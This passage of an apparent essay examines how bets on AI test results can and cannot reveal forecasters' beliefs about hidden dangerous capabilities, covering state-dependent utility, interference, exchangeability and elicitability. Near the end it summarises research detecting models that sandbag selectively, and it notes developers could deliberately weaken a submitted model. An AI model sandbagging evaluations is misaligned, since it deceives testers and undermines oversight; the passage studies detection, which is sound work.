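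Refusing to bet is hard to interpret too. *How can I bet on short timelines* gives a 50% chance that by 2030 it will be too late to prevent disaster from AI, and argues that money is worth almost nothing after that point. Its writer therefore considers a low-interest loan better than any bet, however generous the odds. The writer would rather have help than money, and suggests a trade in which a colleague who expects AI to develop more slowly acts on the writer's view for five years, and then the writer acts on the colleague's.

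Caplan argues that people who took AI doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met a believer who claimed to be doing so. The objection has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% also expects a 50% chance of having to live with the debt. Banks lend little to people without collateral or a steady income, and not everyone has a use for a large sum right away. People also make public bets for publicity. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed.

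A researcher could still learn something from such a bet if he knew enough about the bettor's finances. The 2026 bet doubles Caplan's money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year. Suppose Colbourn would borrow at up to 8% a year above inflation if he were certain of surviving. Over four years, he would then repay at most $1.36 for each dollar borrowed, so accepting the bet for financial reasons would require 2(1 − c) < 1.36, or a credence above 0.32. I made up the 8%, which plays the same role as λ, and the researcher would have to learn the real figure from something other than the bet.

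There is a similar dispute about bond markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish read low interest rates as evidence that investors don't expect world-changing AI soon, because people who expected either extinction or great wealth would save less, which would raise rates. They say anyone who disagrees can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues in reply that rates rise only once many people save less. An investor who bets on rates is therefore betting on when others will change their minds, and could decline the bet despite being quite sure that such AI is near.

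### Recovering the belief by another route

Tsakas has proposed a way to measure beliefs despite state-dependent utility. The running example is a woman whose husband is paralysed. Her credence that he will recover is 0.10, but an extra dollar means far more to her if he does. She will therefore pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Someone who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would put her credence in his recovery at 0.90. (For the numbers to work, λ has to be 81, so this is an illustration and not a typical case.)

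Tsakas's method adds a second uncertain fact, a *proxy*, that she doesn't care about once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Say he is in a drug trial that gives half the patients a placebo, and she knows this but not which group he is in. The researcher asks how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Each answer earns money only in its own case, so it makes no difference how she values money in one case compared with the other. Suppose she answers 0.125 and 0.75. Her overall credence in the placebo must be 0.5, so if s is her credence that he recovers, before she learns his group,

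0.125s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.5,

which gives s = 0.4. Her credence that he had the placebo *and* recovers is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.10, her credence in recovery if he had no drug, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

Testers could toss a coin to decide whether to give an AI model better scaffolding, and keep the outcome secret until they had announced the test result. A forecaster with a stake in that result would then say how likely it was that the model had the better scaffolding if it passed, and how likely if it failed. This works only if she doesn't also care how the coin landed. A developer's employee might care, because a pass without extra help is more alarming than a pass with it. Tsakas describes the same problem for a student in a mathematics contest, who would rather have faced well-trained opponents whether she won or lost. The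 suggested alternative is to use evidence that may be worthless. For example, the researcher tells the forecaster that the model reportedly solved some similar tasks, and that half of the favourable reports he holds are genuine while a computer generated the rest at random. He has to give the proportion among the *favourable* reports. If he gave it for all reports, how likely she thought this one was to be genuine would depend on how likely she thought a pass was, which is what he is trying to measure.

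Tsakas's method replaces the often false assumption that the forecaster has no stake in the result with the assumption that she is indifferent to the proxy. The researcher can make this second assumption plausible by choosing the proxy well, but he can't verify it from her bets. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas's method doesn't clearly avoid this requirement, since the claim that she is indifferent has to rest on something other than her bets.

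The method is more limited in practice. The researcher can pay only after seeing which state occurred, so he can use the method for a test result but not for a hidden capability. Money must also be worth something in every state, which excludes extinction. Finally, the forecaster must reason backwards from results to causes without error. That is a demanding requirement, since many students in the urn experiments misreported a probability shown on their screens. Tsakas suggests measuring people's errors on other problems and correcting for them.

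### When the bettor can affect the result

Ramsey also noticed the problem of interference, writing that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" a person's opinion, just as introducing an electric charge to measure a field disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, develop his remark into an objection to identifying credences with betting prices. In one of their examples, a person is fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she bet on it, she might lie awake trying. They say, roughly, that she should accept a bet on a claim when the price is no higher than her credence that the claim would be true *if she made the bet*, given that she has the chance to make it. That equals her ordinary credence only if having the chance to bet gives her no evidence about the claim and making the bet doesn't affect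 whether the claim is true.

A member of an evaluation team can greatly affect whether the model passes. Suppose a tester thinks the model will pass with probability 0.31 if she does her usual work. If she held a ticket that pays $1 on a pass, she would spend her evenings improving the prompts, and the probability would rise to 0.50. If she had sold the ticket, she would leave a few bugs unfixed, and it would fall to 0.15. Considering each offer separately, she would buy at any price below $0.50 and sell at any price above $0.15. She would take either side at any price between the two, so the researcher can't find a single fair price or infer her 0.31 estimate from her bets.

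The developer has even more control over the result, because it can submit a weaker version of the model or train the model to refuse the tasks. A funder who has bet that the model will pass can pay for another month of capability elicitation, and one who has bet that it will fail can let the grant run out.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that when people bet on actions that are entirely up to them, the odds hardly matter and only the size of the gain does. If a chief executive can make a claim true at a cost of $1 million, a large enough bet will persuade her to do so at almost any odds, but a small one won't. Spohn and Isaac Levi concluded that people have no degrees of belief about the choices they are currently making. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the same argument would rule out degrees of belief about choices the executive will make next year, and she surely has some opinion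 about those.

The size of the stakes also affects whether the tester tries to change the result. Suppose her extra evenings are worth $500 to her, and working them would raise the chance of a pass by 0.19. With a $1,000 ticket, her expected gain from the extra work is only $190, so she doesn't do it, but with a $10,000 ticket it is $1,900, so she does. Small stakes therefore protect against this kind of interference, though they do nothing about λ.

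### When the offer carries information

An outside forecaster can't affect the result, but she may learn from the person who wants to bet with her. Say her credence in a pass is 0.31, and a member of the evaluation staff offers to sell her a ticket. She thinks there is an even chance that he has already seen the result. If he has, he will sell after a failure and buy after a pass. If he hasn't, he is as likely to do one as the other. An offer to sell then has probability 0.75 if the model failed and 0.25 if it passed, and her credence should fall to

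(0.31 × 0.25)/(0.31 × 0.25 + 0.69 × 0.75) ≈ 0.13.

By the same reasoning, an offer to buy should raise it to about 0.57. She will buy from him only below 0.13 and sell to him only above 0.57. There is therefore no price at which she would both buy and sell, whereas the tester would do both at many prices. Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude from such cases that a person may have no betting rate at all, and so no rate that could be identified with her credence.

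A bettor's price can still differ from her credence when she has to name it before the bookmaker chooses a side, which was the usual remedy for strategic pricing. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a bookmaker who insists on this order. His offer doesn't tell her which way to revise her credence, so her credence stays at 0.31, but she still shouldn't name 0.31 as her price to someone who may know the answer.

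Accepting a bet may itself be evidence about the event being bet on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine someone who is confident that she isn't a gambler and is offered a bet on it. If she accepts, that is some evidence that she is one. Whether she should take this into account depends on which theory of rational choice is correct. Under evidential decision theory, she should judge an action by what it would indicate about the world, and under causal decision theory, by what it would bring about. A single bet won't turn her into a gambler, so under causal decision theory she should ignore the evidence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson accept that the example therefore fails for anyone who holds that theory, but not the cases in which the *offer* is informative or the bet affects the event.

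### Which credence should the bet measure?

When the offer of a bet changes someone's credence, the price she will accept changes with it, so the two still match. Bradley and Leitgeb's *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* therefore doesn't count this as a failure, and instead constructs a case, called Forgery, in which the offer gives the bettor no information. Someone tosses a fair coin, and you receive an offer to bet on heads whichever way it lands. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has secretly replaced your banknotes and the bookmaker's with perfect fakes. Since the offer looks the same either way, your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But you shouldn't bet on heads at any odds, because any winnings would be fake and any loss would be in real money.

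In the earlier formula, Forgery is a bet with λ = 0. The banknotes, not the bettor's values, make the winnings worthless, but the effect on the price is the same as with extinction.

Something similar could happen with AI tests. Suppose the organisers of a betting market would cancel all bets and refund the stakes if a model passed a weapons test and the authorities kept the result secret. If the probability that a pass leads to cancellation is v, a ticket on a pass has only a 1 − v chance of paying out when the model passes, so λ = 1 − v. With an even chance of cancellation, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 would again pay only 0.18. Here, at least, the researcher can estimate λ by asking about the cancellation rules.

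Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that a person should bet in line with her credence only when, among other things, the size or existence of the bet doesn't depend on the outcome in a way she can't detect. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think this concedes too little. People who use bets to elicit credences want the credence the person had *before* the offer, and in the simple cases her price doesn't reveal it.

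I think the choice of number depends on its purpose. A researcher studying how the forecaster interpreted a test report needs the 0.31 she held before the staff member approached her. An official deciding whether to release the model may prefer the 0.13, which is better informed, but should know that it comes largely from the forecaster's guess about what somebody else has seen. If ten forecasters receive the same offer and all drop to 0.13, the official has only one piece of evidence.

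A defender of betting prices might say that people are disposed to bet at their original credences, but that the offer of a bet removes this disposition, as a circuit breaker cuts the current when someone touches a wire. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this idea attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if the conditions for showing it nearly always remove it. They also consider a more modest defence from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who compared bets to thermometers, which work well within a limited range. They object that an offer could carry information about any claim, so there is no range within which bets are free from interference.

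A researcher can choose the bettors and the setting as well as the claims. If the researcher pays small sums from their own budget, plainly knows nothing about the result, and questions an outsider who can't touch the test, the outsider can learn little about the result from being offered the bet, and the bet is unlikely to affect it. But the people who know most about a model usually work for its developer or its evaluators, and their prices are the most likely to be distorted in these ways.

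## What bets on test results can reveal about beliefs in a hidden capability

Even without these distortions, bets on test results reveal only part of what a forecaster believes about a hidden capability. Suppose her price for a ticket on a result equals her credence in that result, and she and the researcher agree on how probable each result is at every level of capability. (In practice people often disagree about these likelihoods, which makes beliefs even harder to infer.) People with very different beliefs about a model can still give the same probability to every result they might bet on.

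### Claims that no bet can settle

De Finetti would have objected to asking for a credence in a hidden capability. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he regarded probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty and assigned them only to events that somebody could verify. He judged a set of probabilities incoherent if it exposed the person holding it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone might have a credence of 0.7 that a model has some capability and 0.6 that it lacks it. If an umpire could settle bets on the two claims, she could be made to lose money whichever was true. But if nobody can ever settle them, she loses nothing, and de Finetti's criterion can't be used to distinguish sensible credences from foolish ones.

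Other philosophers think her two numbers are faulty whether or not anyone settles the bets. Ramsey traced the fault to inconsistent preferences, and Howson and Urbach hold that nobody can consistently regard both prices as fair. On these views, a credence in a hidden capability must obey the laws of probability like any other credence.

A bet that pays when someone gets a model to do a task can be won but never lost. One success settles it, but after any number of failures the bettor can still say that better prompts would have worked. A deadline would settle the bet either way, but the bet would then be on whether anyone will demonstrate the capability by that date. The opposite bet, that no prompt will ever get the model to do the task, can be lost but never won. Bets on universal scientific laws have the same problem, since one counterexample refutes a law and no number of confirmations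 proves it. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies defends betting as a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, but says that it can't measure belief in a universal law.

Scientists presumably have degrees of belief in theories that evidence can't settle. Maher's *Betting on Theories* points out that Newtonian mechanics was as well supported as any theory is likely to be and still turned out not to be literally true. Bayesian philosophers of science describe that support as evidence that raised scientists' credence in the theory without settling it. Beliefs about capabilities also affect what people do. Ramsey wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", and an official who delays a release because she thinks a model is probably dangerous has something at stake, even if no bookmaker could ever pay her. De Finetti may have allowed for such cases, since Berkovitz reports that he saw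 "various degrees and shades of meaning" in the idea of verifying an event and accepted some highly idealised kinds of verification.

### Replacing the capability with a series of runs

De Finetti also found a way to replace beliefs about a hidden quantity with beliefs about results. Hintikka notes that it began as a solution to a problem raised by de Finetti's own subjectivism. If every probability is somebody's opinion, it is hard to see what physicists have discovered when they seem to discover how likely an atom of a particular uranium isotope is to decay within a year.

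Take a model that attempts the same task over and over. The runs are *exchangeable* for a forecaster if her credence in any series of results depends only on how many runs succeed, and not on their order. With three runs, she gives the same credence to fail–pass–pass, pass–fail–pass and pass–pass–fail. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, sets out de Finetti's theorem about such beliefs. If her credences have this property for series of any length, they are exactly what they would be if she thought that each run succeeded independently with some unknown chance θ, and had a probability distribution F over the possible values of θ. Her credence in a particular series of n results, s of them successes, is

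∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ),

which is the average of θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ over her beliefs about θ. F also has a meaning in terms of results: it is her distribution for the share of successes in an endless series of runs. De Finetti therefore regarded θ as a "mathematical fiction" that makes her beliefs about results easier to handle. Poirier agrees, and calls the real existence of such parameters "a question only of metaphysical importance".

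The theorem greatly reduces the number of credences a researcher has to ask for. Ten pass-or-fail runs have 1,024 possible series of results, so specifying a forecaster's credences about them generally takes 1,023 numbers. If the runs are exchangeable, ten are enough: her credence that the first run succeeds, that the first two both succeed, and so on up to all ten. These are the averages of θ, θ², …, θ¹⁰ over her beliefs about θ.

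It also shows how people could come to agree about likelihoods. If two people both regard the runs as exchangeable, they must accept the same formula for the probability of a series given θ, so they can disagree only about F.

Test runs are not always exchangeable. If the testers improve their prompt between runs, success is more likely late in the series than early, so order matters. Runs that all use the same clumsy prompt may well be exchangeable, but then θ is only the success rate with that prompt. From here on, θ means the chance of success on a run under fixed conditions, which leaves open what an expert attacker could get out of the model.

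The series of runs must also be one that could continue indefinitely. *DeFinetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (2006) explains why. If each run succeeds independently with the same unknown probability θ, the covariance between any two runs equals the variance of θ, which can't be negative. Suppose a forecaster knows that a model can do exactly three of ten tasks, but not which three, and the testers will draw two different tasks at random. Order doesn't matter, so the draws are exchangeable. But her credence in two successes is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 0.07, which is lower than the 0.09 she would have if the draws were independent. The covariance is therefore negative, so no distribution over θ could produce her credences.

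A realist about capabilities will say that θ describes something real in the model that explains why the runs come out as they do, and that a belief about it has implications for attacks nobody will ever test. De Finetti could answer that an endless series of runs would capture everything in the belief that matters for prediction. That answer is less helpful to a researcher, who can pay out on only a finite number of runs.

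### Two forecasters with the same price

Ana is sure that θ = 0.3. She thinks the model can do the task but often slips, and that every run is like rolling the same loaded die. Ben thinks the model has either mastered the task or not understood it at all. He gives 30% to θ = 1 and 70% to θ = 0. Their credences about runs follow directly:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.30 | 0.30 |
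| Two runs both succeed | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| The second run succeeds, given that the first did | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| At least one of ten runs succeeds | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Ana and Ben both give a single success a probability of 0.3, so a bet on one run can't distinguish their beliefs. A bet on two successes can, because Ana multiplies 0.3 by 0.3 and gets 0.09, while Ben stays at 0.3 because he thinks a model that succeeds once will always succeed.

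Only Ben takes seriously the possibility that the model is fully reliable. But Ana would be much more worried than Ben about an attacker who could make ten attempts and needed only one to work. A researcher who knew only that their prices were both 0.30 would miss both differences.

### What payments can elicit

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of which features of a belief a researcher can learn in this way. In its leading example, a drug company has studied what fraction θ of patients a new drug helps, and may want to misreport what it found. The regulator can run its own trial, but on only one patient. The result provides very little information about θ, but the regulator can make a payment depend on it.

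More generally, an analyst has a belief about θ, given by a probability p(θ) for each value. He submits a report r, the researcher observes a result y, and the analyst receives a payment S(r, y). He cares only about his expected payment, and he and the researcher both know the likelihoods π(y | θ). A feature of his belief, such as his average estimate of θ, is *elicitable* if some payment formula gives him a strictly higher expected payment for reporting it truthfully than for reporting anything else.

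To work out what a report is worth to him, the analyst needs only the probability he gives to each result,

P(y) = Σ p(θ) π(y | θ),

where the sum runs over the values of θ. His expected payment is then the sum of S(r, y) P(y) over the possible results. His belief about θ affects this sum only through P. If two people have different beliefs about θ but the same P, every possible report is worth the same to both of them, so no formula can give both a strict reason to tell the truth about the difference. In the other direction, the researcher can elicit the whole of P by paying a quadratic score on each possible result. The first theorem of Azrieli and colleagues combines these points: a feature of a belief is elicitable exactly when P determines it.

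With one run, P is a single number, the average of θ over the forecaster's belief, so only that average is elicitable. With two runs, the average of θ² is also elicitable, and therefore so is the variance, which is 0 for Ana and 0.21 for Ben. The researcher can infer from Ana's variance of 0 that she regards θ as known, and from her average what she thinks it is.

Many questions about a belief ask for the average of some function g(θ). A credence is one such average, with g(θ) equal to 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false. Azrieli and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible results is finite, such an average is elicitable if and only if the data allow an *unbiased estimate* of g(θ). This means the researcher could assign a number w(y) to each result y so that, whatever θ is, the numbers average out to g(θ) over many repetitions of the test.

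The first example shows what this requires. The forecaster thought a capable model would pass with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1. If we assign 9/7 to a pass and −1/7 to a failure, the average is 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1 for a capable model and 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0 for an incapable one. The assigned number is therefore an unbiased estimate of whether the capability is present. At her credence of 0.31 in a pass, it averages 0.3, which is her credence in the capability. As an estimate from one test, 9/7 is absurd because it exceeds 1, the value for a capability that is certainly present, but an unbiased estimate only needs to be right on average.

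### The credence that θ exceeds a danger threshold

Suppose a company's policy counts a model as dangerous if θ is at least 0.5, and the researcher wants to know a forecaster's credence that θ is that high. The function g is now 0 when θ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

In n runs, a particular series with s successes has probability θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which is a polynomial in θ of degree n. Multiplying such polynomials by fixed numbers and adding them up can produce any polynomial of degree n or less, and no other function. So the average of a function of θ is elicitable from n runs exactly when the function is a polynomial of degree n or less. The threshold function isn't a polynomial of any degree, because it jumps at 0.5 and polynomials have no jumps, so the credence in θ ≥ 0.5 isn't elicitable from any finite number of runs.

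Asking only whether the credence is above or below some cut-off doesn't help, although it works well for events that people can observe. Suppose Carla gives 60% to θ = 0.5 and 40% to θ = 0. Like Ana, she would pay 0.30 for a ticket on one success, but her credence that the model is over the threshold is 0.6 and Ana's is 0. No payment based on one run can give both of them a strict incentive to answer truthfully when asked whether that credence is above 0.33. For any larger number of runs, the same problem arises with other pairs of people.

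The researcher can still bound the credence. With an average of 0.3, the credence is highest when all the probability at or above the threshold sits at exactly 0.5 and the rest sits at 0, as Carla's does. This gives a maximum of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The minimum is 0, as with Ana. In general, if the average m is below the threshold t, the credence lies between 0 and m/t. If m is above t, the credence is at least (m − t)/(1 − t), so an average of 0.8 implies a credence of at least 0.6 in θ ≥ 0.5.

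For a forecaster with an average of 0.3, the bounds of 0 to 0.6 are nearly useless. They don't settle whether to delay the release or even whether to adopt the cheap safeguards. In the earlier example, delay was worthwhile above a credence of 0.33 and the cheap safeguards above 0.05. The bounds are tighter for people who expect failure. If a forecaster would pay only 0.02 for a ticket on one success, her credence in θ ≥ 0.5 is at most 0.04, so even the cheap safeguards are not worthwhile given her beliefs.

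A second run can narrow the range. For someone who pays 0.30 for one success, the possibilities depend on what she would pay for two:

| Price for two successes | Credence that θ ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a price of 0.20, for example, the extreme cases give 10% to θ = 1, 50% to θ = 0 and 40% to a value at the threshold or just below it. If that 40% sits exactly at 0.5, the credence is 0.50, and if it sits slightly lower, the credence is 0.10. No bet on two runs can detect so small a shift. The second price fully determines the credence for Ana and Ben, but a second price of 0.15 adds nothing to the first.

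More runs keep narrowing the range, though slowly. Consider a forecaster who thinks that every possible number of successes is equally likely, which Poirier notes was Bayes's own proposal. Her beliefs about θ are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so her credence in θ ≥ 0.5 is 0.5. A researcher who learned all her credences about the runs could conclude only this:

| Number of runs | Bounds on her credence that θ ≥ 0.5 |
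|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Azrieli and colleagues prove a related result about the forecaster's whole distribution over θ. If it is smooth, without spikes like Ana's or Ben's, the researcher can elicit an approximation whose total squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

All these figures assume that Ana reports her credences exactly, and small errors can change them a lot. If she reported 0.12 for two successes instead of 0.09, the researcher could no longer say that her credence in θ ≥ 0.5 was 0, because it might be as high as 0.43. The false reports in the urn experiments were off by much more than 0.03 on average. With twenty runs, a forecaster would have to state 21 probabilities, many of them tiny. The researcher may well do better with a few prices he trusts than with a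 long, unreliable list.

### Getting an exact answer by assuming more

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by assuming that θ takes only a few possible values. Azrieli and colleagues show that with k possible values, k − 1 runs are always enough to elicit the complete belief. One test was therefore enough in the first example, where the model either had the capability or lacked it.

However, the estimate can depend more on the assumed values of θ than on the bets. The forecaster who pays 0.30 for one success and 0.20 for two illustrates this. If the possible values of θ are 0, 0.5 and 1, her prices imply probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so her credence in θ ≥ 0.5 is exactly 0.50. If the middle value is 0.4 instead, the same prices imply a credence of 0.13. Such an exact figure is trustworthy only if the forecaster herself thinks in terms of the assumed values, and we can't tell from her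 prices for two runs whether she does.

Bets on test results often can't elicit even her best single guess about θ. One run is enough to elicit her average. But no finite number of runs can elicit her *median*, the value she thinks θ is equally likely to be above or below, or her *mode*, the value she finds most likely. Ana and Ben have the same average, for example, but Ana's median is 0.3 and Ben's is 0. Azrieli and colleagues also show that, for a finite set of possible values, any data good enough to elicit the mode would elicit the entire belief. To see why, suppose the data can't distinguish some pair of beliefs. Start from a belief that gives every value the same probability, and shift it very slightly in the direction from one of the pair to the other. The probabilities of the results stay the same but the most likely value changes, so the data can't elicit the mode. Surveys commonly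 ask forecasters for medians, which is reasonable when the quantity will become known, but for a hidden success rate, no payment based on a fixed number of runs can reward an honest median.

It is often better to drop the threshold. Policies use thresholds because they are easy to state, but the harm a model can do rarely jumps at θ = 0.5. If officials fear an attacker who can make ten attempts, they need the forecaster's credence in at least one success in ten runs, which is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰. Because this is a polynomial of degree ten, ten runs under the same conditions are enough to elicit it exactly. The researcher can sell a ticket that pays if any of the ten runs succeeds. Ana would pay 0.97 for it, Carla 0.60 and Ben 0.30, although all three would pay 0.30 for a ticket on one run.

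### Data for payment and data for learning

The regulator learns almost nothing about how well a drug works from a single patient, but that patient's result is enough to reward the company for reporting its average honestly. Azrieli and colleagues show that even noisier data can be enough. Suppose the result that determines the payment is genuine with probability 0.9, and otherwise comes from the toss of a fair coin. A success appears with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ. Anyone who knows how the noise works can recover the analyst's average for θ by subtracting 0.05 from his credence in a success and dividing by 0.9. Payments fail to elicit anything about θ only if the noise makes the results independent of it. For example, if the researcher sees the true result half the time and its opposite the other half, a success appears with probability 0.5 whatever θ is.

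Now suppose the announced result is genuine only one time in ten and is otherwise decided by a fair coin, so that a success is announced with probability 0.45 + 0.1θ. Ben's credence that a success will be announced is 0.48, from which the researcher can recover his average of 0.30. But an announced success would raise his credence that the model is fully capable only from 0.30 to about 0.34. An agency that had to keep a weapons test result secret could settle forecasters' bets this way while revealing little about the result, as long as the forecasters trusted its coin.

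The cost of noise is larger payments. To give Ben the same incentives as any scheme that pays between 0 and 1 on a genuine result, the researcher may need payments anywhere between −4.5 and 5.5. He can add a fixed sum so that Ben never owes money, but the spread is still ten times as wide, which makes any aversion to risk more important. He can't get around this by paying in chances of a prize, because a chance has to stay between 0 and 1. He would have to shrink the payments to fit, and would be left with a tenth of the incentive. The researcher also has to read the prices more finely, since a difference of 0.10 between two people's averages now shows up as a difference of 0.01. (How to write payment formulas for noisy results is a subject of its own.)

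Statisticians usually compare sources of data by David Blackwell's standard: one source is more informative than another if someone who had its results could imitate the other's by adding noise. Azrieli and colleagues prove that a more informative source can always elicit at least as much, but a source that can elicit at least as much need not be more informative. It only needs to be possible to write the probabilities of the other source's results as weighted sums of the probabilities of its own, and some of the weights may be negative. Negative weights let the researcher subtract the effect of the coin tosses in calculations, though nobody can remove them from an actual result.

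Extra data also don't automatically strengthen the incentive to report honestly. If the researcher runs ten trials instead of one but keeps an honest analyst's expected earnings the same at each possible belief, the expected penalty for misstating the average doesn't change.

The variety of possible results can matter more than the number of observations. In the German tank problem, an army has θ tanks numbered from 1 upwards, and the enemy sees the number on one of them at random. Bets on that single number are enough to reveal an analyst's entire belief about θ, including his credence that θ is at most some threshold m. The number can be given a score of 1 if it is at most m, −m if it is m + 1, and 0 if it is above m + 1. If there are m tanks or fewer, the score is always 1. If there are more, the m chances of scoring 1 exactly cancel the one chance of scoring −m, so the average score is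 0. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of whether θ is at most m, which no fixed number of pass-or-fail runs can provide.

A test of an AI model could come close to this if the testers ran the model until it first succeeded and forecasters bet on how many runs that would take. With no limit on the number of runs, the bets would reveal a forecaster's whole belief about θ. With a limit of twenty, they would reveal exactly as much as bets on the full results of twenty runs. Her credence that the first k runs all fail is the average of (1 − θ)ᵏ over her belief about θ, and those averages for k from 1 to 20 determine the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ²⁰. If θ is 0.3, the testers would stop after 3.3 runs on average, so they could settle the bets with far fewer runs, but they would also learn far less about the model than if they had completed all twenty.

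## How people reason from test results to capability

To infer a forecaster's credence in a capability from her price, the researcher needs her likelihoods, which are the chances she gives a capable model and an incapable model of passing the test. So far we have assumed he knows them, but in practice he usually doesn't. Without them, he can learn very little from her price about what she thinks the model can do.

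### One price and three credences

Dora, Emil and Farah would each pay 0.31 for a ticket that pays 1 if a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, but for different reasons:

| | Credence in the capability | Chance of a pass if capable | Chance of a pass if not | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.085 + 0.225 = 0.31 |
| Emil | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31 |
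| Farah | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 |

Dora doubts that the model is dangerous but thinks the test is easy to pass by a shortcut. Farah thinks the model is probably dangerous but that the testers have only an even chance of showing it. Emil has the same beliefs as the forecaster in the first example.

Once the result is in, their credences should be:

| | After a pass | After a failure |
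|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Emil | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Farah | 0.97 | 0.43 |

In the earlier calculation, safeguards were worthwhile above a credence of 0.05 and a delay above 0.33. If the model fails the test, Dora would therefore drop the safeguards, Emil would keep them, and Farah would delay the release. An official who had seen only their three identical prices could not have predicted these different decisions.

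If the researcher assumes only that capable models pass more often than incapable ones, a price of 0.31 is consistent with any credence between 0 and 1. Bounding the likelihoods narrows this range. Suppose he is sure that a forecaster gives a capable model at least a 0.8 chance of passing and an incapable one at most a 0.1 chance. Her credence that the model is capable must then lie between (0.31 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.23, and 0.31/0.8, or about 0.39.

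A researcher could also ask people how likely the model would be to pass if it had the capability. An honest answer would give him a number he lacks, but he can't pay people for accuracy, because nobody will find out whether the model has the capability. He has the same problem if he asks how much a pass would raise their credence that it does.

He could instead offer bets on several runs of the test. Suppose all three people think that the runs are independent once it is fixed whether the model is capable. They would then pay:

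| | One pass | Two passes in two runs | Three passes in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.31 | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| Emil | 0.31 | 0.199 | 0.154 |
| Farah | 0.31 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

Three prices are enough to solve for three unknowns, the credence and the two likelihoods. However, Dora's and Farah's prices for a one-dollar ticket differ by only about two cents for two passes, and by less than a tenth of a cent for three. To tell a credence of 0.10 from one of 0.60, the researcher would have to rely on differences far smaller than the usual errors in people's reports. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful because a model that refuses the task on one run will probably refuse it on the next. A forecaster who expects refusals will therefore price two passes higher than independence implies.

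### Bets on models whose abilities are known

A more promising approach is to have people bet on *other* models. The researcher finds a model that has already shown the capability, gives it to testers who don't know its history, and sells tickets on whether it will pass. Dora would pay 0.85, Emil 0.80 and Farah 0.50. He repeats this with a model that almost certainly lacks the capability, and they would pay 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025. Anyone can check these results, so he can reward honest answers. Putting each person's three prices into the earlier formula, p = (q − b)/(a − b), gives credences of 0.10 for Dora, 0.30 for Emil and 0.60 for Farah.

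A suitable incapable model is harder to find than a capable one, because failing the test doesn't prove that a model is incapable. The researcher might choose a small, old model to be safe, but a strong model without the capability may be much better at passing by a shortcut. If Dora would pay only 0.05 for a bet that the small model will pass, the researcher will calculate her credence that the strong model is capable as 0.26/0.80, or about 0.33, when it is really 0.10.

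Prices for known models are useful only if the forecaster thinks the new model resembles them. A developer could make the comparison closer by training one copy of the new model to do the task and removing the relevant knowledge from another. But the forecaster might still think that a capability the model acquired on its own would be harder to detect than one its developer had just trained into it.

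Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured likelihoods this way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* for a related question, whether a model is *sandbagging* (changing its behaviour to mislead its testers). They created known cases by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some versions of this instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. A statistical check caught at least 80% of these selective cases when its threshold was set to flag 10% of ordinary models.

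A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 that a model is sandbagging selectively should raise it to about 0.77 if the check flags the model. This assumes that the model would sandbag as clumsily as one instructed to do so. If she expects it to have learned something subtler in training, she should use a figure lower than 0.8, but she can't learn how much lower from experiments with prompted models.

### The models of ability that analysts assume

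The sandbagging check looks for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. It therefore needs a measure of difficulty, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took from *item response theory*. This theory, which educators use to score standardised exams, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In a common version, someone with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

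1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − d))).

The number d is the question's difficulty, and a test-taker whose ability equals d has a 50% chance of success. The number k is the question's *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes d. Ability is now measured on a scale, whereas the first example had only "capable" and "incapable".

Treating the whole test as one question, and placing an incapable model at 0 and a capable one at 1, we can translate the three forecasters' likelihoods into these terms:

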